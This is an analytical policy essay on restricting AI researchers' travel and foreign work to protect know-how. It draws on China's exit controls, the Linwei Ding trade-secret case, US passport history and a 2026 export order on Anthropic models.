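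Research on other industries supports the idea that know-how moves with people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises studies of "learning by hiring", in which companies gained technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that had it. It also cites studies that found restrictions on mobility affected how well companies absorbed outside knowledge. These findings do not rule out that the same know-how could have spread in other ways.

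Tacit knowledge also affects how useful a leaked secret is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineering talent to follow it. A state that kept its experienced engineers away from a rival might therefore make the rival's stolen documents less useful, which is a better argument for restrictions than any Russia made before the European Court of Human Rights.

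However, it is mainly an argument for restricting work rather than movement. A researcher in Munich who could not leave Germany could still advise a laboratory in Shenzhen by video call, if it was willing to share its screens with her. A limit on foreign work would forbid that job wherever she did it, but would still let her visit her parents abroad. An exit ban would help with enforcement, as Vanunu's does, but the same reasoning would justify confining anyone who might break a law and flee.

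### What a rival can discover for itself

Keeping a researcher in the country achieves little if a rival's own staff can find the same methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how much hardware was needed to discover 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from large amounts of data. Each innovation appears in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

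For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and, where he could, worked out the capacity of the chips. He then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. A cap of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips.

Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for the research. This supports Scher and colleagues' argument for restricting research as well as chips. But it weakens the case for confining researchers, because a rival with capable staff could make many of the same discoveries without hiring anyone from abroad.

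The study counts the experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models. It also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything that developers do to a model after pretraining. The amount of hardware used is growing, and if the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. But researchers who had few chips would probably use them more carefully, so a cap might block fewer innovations than expected from Barnett's figures.

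The need for larger tests gives governments a better reason to worry about departing staff. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. A researcher from a frontier laboratory knows which ones still worked, and could save a rival months of expensive testing. Yet part of this knowledge is a list of what worked and what failed, which she could send by email.

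### How long a secret stays valuable

An exit ban should not last longer than the know-how it protects stays secret. Nobody can measure that period directly, but a rough indication is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

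Epoch compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average gap at three months.

If a secret loses most of its value in four to six months, a five-year exit ban like Russia's would be far too long, and even the year-long non-competes at Google DeepMind would be rather long.

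But the estimate probably understates how long the leading laboratories' secrets last. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open and closed models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

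The gap in methods may be even larger. Buck and Anders note that open developers have probably relied heavily on distillation, which lets them copy what a model can do without learning how its developer built it. Epoch also measured the four-month gap while researchers were freely changing jobs and exchanging gossip. Without those leaks, open developers might have been much further behind or only slightly further, and the figure doesn't show which.

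Whether restricting people keeps know-how in depends heavily on what the secret is, as OpenAI's reasoning models show. OpenAI had an early version of the technology by November 2023 and kept it from the public for about ten months, until it released its o1 model in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that copying can be so fast because laboratories put much more effort into something once another laboratory has shown it is possible. After o1's release, no restriction on OpenAI's staff could have hidden the fact that such a model was possible.

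Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A fixed restriction period for everyone would therefore be too long for some researchers and too short for others.

### What criminal law already reaches: Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the chips and software it uses to train large AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded Google's files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors later alleged that he had taken more than 1,000 files. Meanwhile, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models.

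In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions remained, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

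On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of twelve months in prison. That was more than the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

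Prosecutors could convict Ding of theft without proving that he had worked for a foreign state, and without restricting any of his colleagues. An exit ban would not have prevented the uploads, which he made while he worked at Google. It could have stopped his trips to China to meet investors, but only if the government had imposed it before suspecting him. That would probably have meant barring everyone with similar access from leaving the country.

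The case also shows the limits of criminal law. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024, after he had left Google. If he had settled in China by then, they would have had little chance of bringing him to trial. Supporters of strict controls could also argue that a sentence of less than a year will not deter someone who hopes to found a successful AI company. Congress could respond by increasing the penalty, which would affect only convicted people and so would be milder than restricting every researcher who might steal.

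Criminal law also does little about what a person remembers from ordinary work. Ding circulated a Zhisuan document, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that included the line "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform". If Ding had taken only his experience to China, prosecutors would have had no stolen files to show the jury. A foreign-work permit requirement could cover that situation, but a trade-secret prosecution probably could not unless he had memorised something specific and confidential.

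### Whether a delay would be worth the cost

A restriction can be useful even if it doesn't stop every leak. Scher thinks keeping methods secret would delay forbidden projects at first but give no lasting assurance that they had made no progress. A short delay could matter a great deal if the leading laboratory needs a few extra months to make a dangerous system safe. Buck and Anders guess that access to one company's private information is worth about two and a half months of foresight to a well-connected safety researcher. They add that two months could be worth far more if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

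How long a restriction delays the spread of know-how depends on the other ways it can spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a short idea could leak in six independent ways, each with a 30% chance of happening within a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 88%, and an exit ban that closed one channel would reduce it only to about 83%. Now suppose that tacit skill could reach a rival in only two independent ways, with a 30% chance that an expert moves there and a 10% chance that one advises it remotely. Stopping the move would reduce the total risk from 37% to 10%.

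A government could therefore make a reasonable case for restricting a few people whose skill a rival badly needs and cannot get any other way. It would have a much weaker case for restricting thousands of people on the grounds that they know short facts, which could leak in many other ways.

The delay also has to outweigh the know-how lost when a restriction prompts researchers to leave. Parliaments usually debate a new law for months, and researchers who expected an exit ban could leave during that time. If even 2% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies left, 100 experienced people would take their tacit knowledge abroad at once. Michigan lost inventors to other states after it began enforcing non-competes, but that is only indirect evidence about a national exit ban.

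A government could prevent a rush to leave by announcing the ban and enforcing it on the same day. But that would restrict people who had accepted their jobs under different rules, and it would leave legislators little time to define who needed to stay. It also would not keep in the know-how that AI systems produce as they take over more of the research.

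## China's exit controls on AI specialists

According to news reports, China already makes some AI specialists at private companies ask permission before they go abroad. The government has published rules on exit bans, technology exports and foreign investment, but everything known about this requirement comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Officials advise leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States | Unnamed sources |
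| March 2026 | Officials bar two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving | Unnamed sources |
| By May 2026 | Selected AI staff at private companies need approval for trips abroad | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Border rules allow exit bans over industrial or technological security | Published regulation |
| By 28 September 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Unnamed sources |
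| 16 October 2026 | Ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |
| December 2026 | New investment rules limit the posting of staff abroad | Official rules, as described in the press |

### Permission to travel

For years China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Its first measures for private AI companies were milder. It advised against visits to the United States, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, but did not ban them. Some AI engineers also had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for approval.

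Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Bloomberg's sources said that the controls covered founders, researchers and executives, and that officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people would be affected. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

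It is less certain that researchers have had to give up their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, citing Bloomberg, that top engineers have been asked to hand theirs to their employers. But the version in The Straits Times mentions passports only in connection with state-owned companies.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now covered the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips. According to a summary by OBOZ.UA, a Ukrainian news site, two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had told several people about the requirement. It was unclear whether it applied to all such families, but Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time.

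If these reports are right, a requirement that began around the start of 2026 had reached some specialists' children by September. The reports mention no published rule or court, so officials could apparently widen the control by telling more people that it applied to them. This is good evidence of how fast a control can grow when judges do not check it. The growth looks faster than it was, though, because China was extending long-standing restrictions on state scientists' families to a new group. The dates are also those of news reports, and officials may have acted earlier.

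China's exit controls cannot show how far a democracy would extend similar controls, because a democracy would start with different institutions. Taiwan, for example, also requires some engineers to ask permission to visit China, but under a published law and with a right of appeal.

### The Manus founders

Manus makes AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It started in China in 2022 and soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. The following month China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

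In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Neither man had been charged, and Meta said the sale was lawful. They could still travel within China, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*, which adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

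In April China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). The Financial Times then reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told his staff he would soon return to Singapore (now財經, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*). There is no confirmation that he has left China.

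The timing suggests that officials used the ban to put pressure on the company, or to keep the founders available for questioning. They can hardly have hoped to keep the men's know-how in China, because the core team already worked in Singapore. Undoing the sale was also apparently enough to end the ban, although it did not reduce what Xiao and Ji knew.

### The border rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved new border regulations on 29 June 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July, and the government published them on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026).

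Article 4 of China's exit and entry regulation allows the commerce ministry and other State Council departments to stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The article sets no time limit for such a ban, whereas bans for passport fraud, illegal border crossing or endangering national security while abroad last between six months and three years.

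Under Article 6, officials must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress, but the article does not specify those remedies. Officials may also withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban that protects technological security could easily fall under that exception, and a researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport. Under Article 3, officials may ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check why they are travelling, and may stop anyone who gives a false reason. A researcher who said she was going on holiday but had a job interview in California would risk being stopped.

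The Chinese lawyers Song and Guan (2026) write in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that officials may not ban someone from leaving China solely because of her occupation or employer, since Article 4 requires a violation. But CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that informs companies about trade controls, thinks the rules give a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule.

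The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan. CISTEC's description better fits Article 12(5) of China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, which lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests. As written, the new ground is narrower than this existing power.

The permits that Bloomberg described do not fit the new rules, because officials reportedly chose people for their importance rather than for anything they had done. Song and Guan say that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. The permits must therefore rest on the older law or on unpublished instructions. Song and Guan add that a public official's travel without her employer's approval is generally an internal matter, and that border officers can enforce a ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed one. If the same is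 true of AI researchers, one who left without permission might be able to board her flight but lose her job.

### What counts as breaking an export rule

A researcher might break an export rule through remote access or even a conversation. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether either could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They also recommend a compliance review before an employee joins a foreign competitor, and name AI among the fields that need particular care. A cautious company might well restrict its staff more than the law requires.

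On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export control list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, says the draft would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17. The draft covers methods for designing and training the largest models, as well as the models' weights and code. One threshold for restriction is two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

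That threshold applies to technologies, not to people, but a longer list would give researchers more ways to break an export rule, and so give officials more grounds for an exit ban. The list was still a draft in mid-November, although companies had been required to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The commerce ministry says most AI technology could still leave the country freely. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

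New rules on overseas investment followed in December. Eurasia Group, a political consultancy, believes they aim to keep talent as well as technology in China, Singh reports in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*. The rules ban transfers of restricted technology, including by sending employees abroad to work or train, according to UA.News' *China tightens control over companies’ overseas investments*. A start-up that moved its engineers to Singapore, as Manus did, might break these rules.

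### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials say some citizens have gone abroad and illegally transferred technology there, according to a translated interview reposted by Webull. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing, defended the border rules on the justice ministry's website as necessary and urgent for national security (聯合新聞網's *大陸祭出入境新規 加嚴管制 915上路*). The cyberspace regulator has assured ordinary travellers that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

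The Chinese government also has reason to worry about poaching. A foreign company can hire a team or buy the whole start-up, as Meta tried to do, and obtain the team's know-how without stealing anything. A Chinese official could fear lavish American offers as Aschenbrenner feared Chinese ones, and could point out that the 2022 American chip rule also restricts people.

Chinese executives have also faced a real risk of arrest abroad. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home until September 2021. Many Chinese saw her as a hostage in a trade dispute. The risk of arrest is a good reason to warn a well-known founder against flying to San Francisco, but a weaker reason to make a researcher ask permission for every foreign trip. Russia made a similar argument at the European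 Court of Human Rights, but it failed because officials had not assessed the danger to each person.

The commerce ministry said the October export controls would prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Supporters of controls on dangerous AI would recognise this reasoning. Keeping dangerous methods away from criminals and terrorists abroad does improve safety, but neither the export controls nor the travel permits stop anyone from building a more dangerous model inside China.

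### The controls under the necessity and proportionality test

The border rules partly meet the requirement of a clear law. The government has published them and they specify who decides, but their grounds are vague. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that the security and criminal activities they cover "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The permits fail this requirement outright if, as it seems, no published rule sets out which researchers need one or how officials will decide.

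Technological security may count as national security, which is a permitted aim under Article 12(3) of the ICCPR. Industrial security is more doubtful, because it could mean no more than protecting Chinese companies from competition, an economic aim that the article does not allow.

Exit controls might keep more know-how in China than they did in Russia, which had given up the Soviet controls on letters and foreign contacts. China still censors the Internet and monitors communications, so a researcher there would find it harder to send secrets abroad. But Chinese companies publish much of their work. DeepSeek, for example, let anyone download the weights of its R1 model. Exit controls can protect only tacit knowledge and what the companies don't publish.

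The restrictions on families are the hardest to justify. A researcher's husband may know nothing about training models, so keeping him in China does not directly protect any secrets, but it would give her a strong reason to return from trips abroad and make it difficult for the family to emigrate together. The government might reply that foreign agents could put pressure on relatives abroad, but unless it has evidence about the particular family, it is restricting the husband to control the researcher.

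Officials could have taken milder measures, such as keeping to warnings about particular countries or using the September rules against people who had broken an export law.

China has not ratified the ICCPR, so these controls do not breach a binding treaty duty on the right to leave. A researcher barred from attending a conference or taking a foreign job could still rely on the right to science in the ICESCR, which binds China. However, China has not accepted that treaty's procedure for individual complaints. A researcher's spouse who is not a scientist would have difficulty using even the right-to-science argument.

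### Recruitment and return

Bloomberg expects the controls to make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Engineers who want an international career may have to decide early whether to stay in China. This works against the policy, because an engineer who expects to need a permit once she becomes important has a good reason to leave before then. She would take less know-how with her than a senior colleague would, but she would develop the rest while working for a foreign employer.

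The controls may also discourage people already abroad from going to China. A Chinese doctoral student in California could once accept a job in Hangzhou knowing that she could leave again if it went badly. Now she would have to consider that if she succeeded, she and perhaps her children might lose the freedom to travel. The Manus case is a further warning to founders abroad, since Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore but could not leave China after attending a meeting in Beijing.

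A Kyodo report summarised by the Thai site RYT9 says that businesses are worried too, and that the border rules target executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. But these harms are still mostly predictions, and the published accounts give no figures for resignations, rejected offers or researchers who decided not to return.

Chinese AI companies have not visibly suffered yet. The Straits Times reported in October that they had made significant progress over the summer in closing the gap with leading American companies. But a few months is too short to judge, because a company can keep advancing with its current staff while fewer good people apply.

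## Whether controls on scientists stay limited in a democracy

*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that China has extended travel controls from researchers to their families. In a democracy, courts, elections and a free press could stop controls from spreading this way. People who warn of authoritarian drift doubt that these institutions are enough. They expect a limited control to reach more people, last longer and receive weaker review until it erodes democratic government. The United States is a good test because it has restricted scientists on security grounds several times since 1950.

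### How a limited control could grow

Suppose Congress let officials stop an AI researcher from leaving the country if they had evidence that she planned to take secrets to a hostile state. If the evidence came from an informant, officials would ask the judge not to show it to her. The judge would then hear only the officials' side on the most important point, and might well hesitate to overrule them.

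The next case might involve a researcher with foreign contacts but no known plan. If the law used a vague category such as "security risk", officials could restrict him without going back to Congress. They would also find it easy to renew the orders, because an official who lifted one would be blamed if the researcher then joined a rival, while hardly anyone would notice another year's extension. Israel renewed its orders against Vanunu for at least 20 years.

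Officials who restrict one researcher could then argue that her colleagues know the same methods and should be restricted too. Because researchers can share those methods by email, officials would also have a reason to read the whole group's messages. The government could also use these powers against researchers who criticise it.

Critics have applied parts of this argument to AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policymakers who are unsure how AI affects national security may over-regulate to guard against the worst case, for example with publication blackouts and travel restrictions on researchers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) repeats its experts' view that tighter restrictions will not fully stop valuable technology from spreading.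 If so, officials will keep finding leaks that seem to justify more restrictions.

Some supporters of a halt to AI development already suggest combining controls on people with controls on communication. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking key researchers' location and affiliation, and monitoring their computers, among the possible parts of a halt. The paper suggests both openly, so it is not an example of limited controls gradually expanding. But a government that had adopted only the tracking would already have an argument for adding the monitoring.

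Scher and colleagues hope that a research ban could stay relatively narrow and do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it might have to be somewhat broad within the field. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the lawyers Khawam and Schnabel argue that published rules and graduated checks can protect secrets without excluding whole groups. Both replies assume that somebody will stop officials who go too far. Each predicted expansion of the controls depends on how officials behave, and a judge or legislature can block it. The American record shows how often judges and legislatures have done so and how long they took.

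### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older American sources) was a Chinese aerodynamicist who arrived at the California Institute of Technology in 1936. He helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

In 1950 the government accused Qian of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. He decided to go back to China, but immigration officers arrested him as he was about to leave and held him for about two weeks. For the next five years the government threatened to deport him as a dangerous foreigner while refusing to let him leave because of what he knew. He could not travel outside Los Angeles County without permission.

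A new immigration law in 1952 and a presidential proclamation in 1953 strengthened the U.S. government's power to stop foreigners from leaving if their knowledge might endanger national security. The government kept some 120 Chinese intellectuals in the country, many for years.

According to Qi's *Qian Xuesen*, the United States released Qian in 1955 in exchange for captured American airmen. *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, a personal blog post by Daniel, adds that President Eisenhower approved the release because any classified information Qian had in 1950 was out of date. If that is right, officials considered the secrets he remembered but overlooked his ability to lead a research programme. Qian went on to help create China's missile and space programmes. China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

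Refusing to let Qian go, as a supporter of exit bans might have preferred, would have meant holding him for most of his life, because his most valuable know-how was general skill, which did not expire. He also kept learning during his confinement, when he wrote a well-known textbook on automatic control. China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly, because it received Soviet missiles and advisers in the late 1950s.

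Theodore von Kármán, Qian's mentor at Caltech, blamed the government's treatment of him, writing in *Dr. Tsien of Red China* that Qian went home bitter about what he felt was injustice. Qian had applied for citizenship, which suggests he planned to stay, though nobody can know whether he would have. The government's actions, including measures meant to keep his knowledge from China, seem to have led him to work for China when he might have worked for the United States all his life.

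### Passports, from Pauling to Agee

American citizens had similar problems. In 1948, according to Lewis's *Kent v. Dulles* (2022), the State Department stopped issuing passports to communists, communist sympathisers and people it considered security risks. An official could count almost anyone with left-wing opinions as a sympathiser.

In 1952 the State Department refused a passport to Linus Pauling, a leading chemist who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He had wanted to attend a London meeting on the structure of proteins, his own subject, but the department told him that the trip would not be in the best interests of the United States. The popular story that this refusal kept Pauling from discovering the structure of DNA is doubtful. In the story, he would have seen the crucial X-ray photographs in London, but he visited England that summer on a limited passport and did not go to the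 laboratory that had them. He had more trouble with later applications, but received a passport in time to collect his Nobel Prize in 1954.

The painter Rockwell Kent wanted to go to England and to a peace congress in Helsinki. The State Department would not consider his passport application until he swore that he was not a communist, and he refused. In June 1958, the US Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four in *Kent v. Dulles*. It held that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, so only Congress may restrict it, and any power that Congress delegates needs adequate standards. Congress had not authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports because of people's beliefs, but the judgment did not prevent it from doing so. Eisenhower asked for new legislation, but no bill passed both houses.

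On the same day, the US Supreme Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles*, the case of a physicist named Weldon Dayton. In 1954 he had applied for a passport to take a research job in Bombay, and the State Department had refused, partly because of confidential information about people he was said to know. His case is closer than Kent's to that of an AI researcher with a job offer abroad. But the court reversed the refusal for the reasons given in *Kent*, and the majority did not decide whether Dayton's hearing had been fair or whether the department could rely on grounds it would not disclose.

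Congress had gone further against members of the Communist Party. A 1950 law made it a crime for members of a registered communist organisation to apply for or use a passport. In 1962 the State Department revoked the passports of Herbert Aptheker, a historian, and other party officers. The US Supreme Court struck down this part of the law in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), because it applied regardless of what members knew about the party's aims, where they wanted to go or what they planned to do there. Even a member who applied for a passport to visit a sick relative would have committed a crime. An act of Congress that barred all the staff of frontier AI laboratories from foreign travel would have the same weakness.

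In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court gave the government more power over passports. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and sources, and had published many names. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979, telling him why and offering him a prompt hearing. The Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. No statute expressly gave the Secretary of State power to revoke passports on national security grounds, but the majority found that Congress had approved it by leaving a long-standing policy in place. The majority did not think it mattered that the department had rarely used the power. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought that *Kent* required evidence that officials had actually used it.

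Agee had carried out a public plan, and the government had judged him as an individual, so the ruling does not support a ban on a whole profession. But the regulation still lets the State Department refuse or revoke the passport of someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. A future Secretary of State could decide, without any new law, that training models for a Chinese laboratory was likely to cause such damage. The researcher could challenge that decision in court, but *Agee* would support the government's claim that it had the authority to make it.

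### The China Initiative

In late 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and other threats from China. Thorp (2022) recounts in *The China Initiative must end* that Sessions wanted to protect universities and research institutions as well as defence and intelligence targets.

The threat of Chinese espionage was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal secrets from American aviation companies, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors often accused university scientists of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on official forms, not of giving secrets to China. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* argues that the programme's focus had shifted from espionage to scientists with any affiliation to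 China.

Investigators had looked into at least 150 scientists and charged two dozen, the South China Morning Post reported. Several prosecutions failed. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a year after arresting him. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him. But prosecutors won some university cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his links to China and of tax offences.

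The Justice Department formally ended the programme on 23 February 2022. It continued to pursue cases under a broader strategy against hostile states, and Chinese scientists doubted that its practice had changed much.

To study how scientists reacted, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% said they felt unsafe, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants. The researchers also tracked moves using the affiliations on scientific papers. Departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. An earlier report from the same research, described in South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based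 ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*, counted at least 1,400 moves from American to Chinese institutions in one year.

These figures do not show how many people left because of the initiative. Departures were already rising before 2018, China was offering good jobs, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel. The survey covers scientists who chose to respond, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Most of the China-born scientists still intended to stay. Even if the initiative caused only a quarter of 1,400 departures, that would be 350 people, far more than prosecutors charged.

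Investigations also spread beyond the Justice Department. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent about six years looking into grant holders' undeclared foreign links. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that afterwards scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less, and their work had less impact overall. Two of the twelve scientists interviewed for the study had lost their NIH funding for several years. The agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, eventually acknowledged that the government had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

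In June 2026, immigration lawyers and activists said that the government was again targeting Chinese scientists (Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel that scrutiny of researchers with links to China had risen sharply, although most investigations had not yet led to charges (Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). A 2026 spending bill had earlier included a plan to revive the original China Initiative, but Congress dropped the plan after protests. If Fisher is right, the government has resumed the practice without formally reviving the programme.

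### Foreign staff at American AI laboratories

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). The order relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

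Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered this workaround minor. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone.

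Officials had responded to a fault in a model with a rule about foreigners, although an American could exploit the fault just as easily. The restriction might also have spread quickly. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that if the government applied the same policy to every laboratory, building frontier models might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that other companies could be affected if their foreign employees used the models through internal software.

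Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models. Some people therefore suspected retaliation, but the administration said the order was unrelated to the dispute. The government lifted the order on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

The quick retreat is evidence that a democracy can correct itself, but no court was involved. Anthropic could send a technical team to Washington, and the order was cutting off customers around the world. A single researcher who lost access to her work would have had much less influence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, until companies objected. The companies had a strong reason to object, since roughly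 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A narrower order against, say, 50 Iranian and Chinese engineers would hurt the companies much less and might meet less resistance.

Khawam and Schnabel would replace such orders with rules that defence and chip companies have long used to manage foreign employees' access. Most staff would need only to have their immigration status checked and their names compared against official lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and money, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face continuous vetting. Nationality alone would not normally decide the result. These rules would make it harder for officials to use vague categories or exclude a whole group overnight.

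The plan would still have some features that worry critics. Laboratories would log what employees typed into internal models and what the models returned. The government would keep sensitive intelligence about an employee to itself and send the company only a recommendation, so she might lose her post without learning why. Congress could also suspend some of the state privacy rules that now let employees see reports about themselves. Khawam and Schnabel give good reasons for each measure, but the plan would need an independent person who could see the secret evidence and hear the employee's side. Chinese nationals might also have to stay out of weapons-related safety tests, whatever their personal record, because American arms-export rules normally deny them licences.

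New incidents sustain the demand for restrictions. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, on suspicion of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, then called for more scrutiny of foreigners at AI companies (Mint's *AI national security threat*). One arrest is little evidence about other foreign employees, and planting a hidden recorder is already illegal for everyone.

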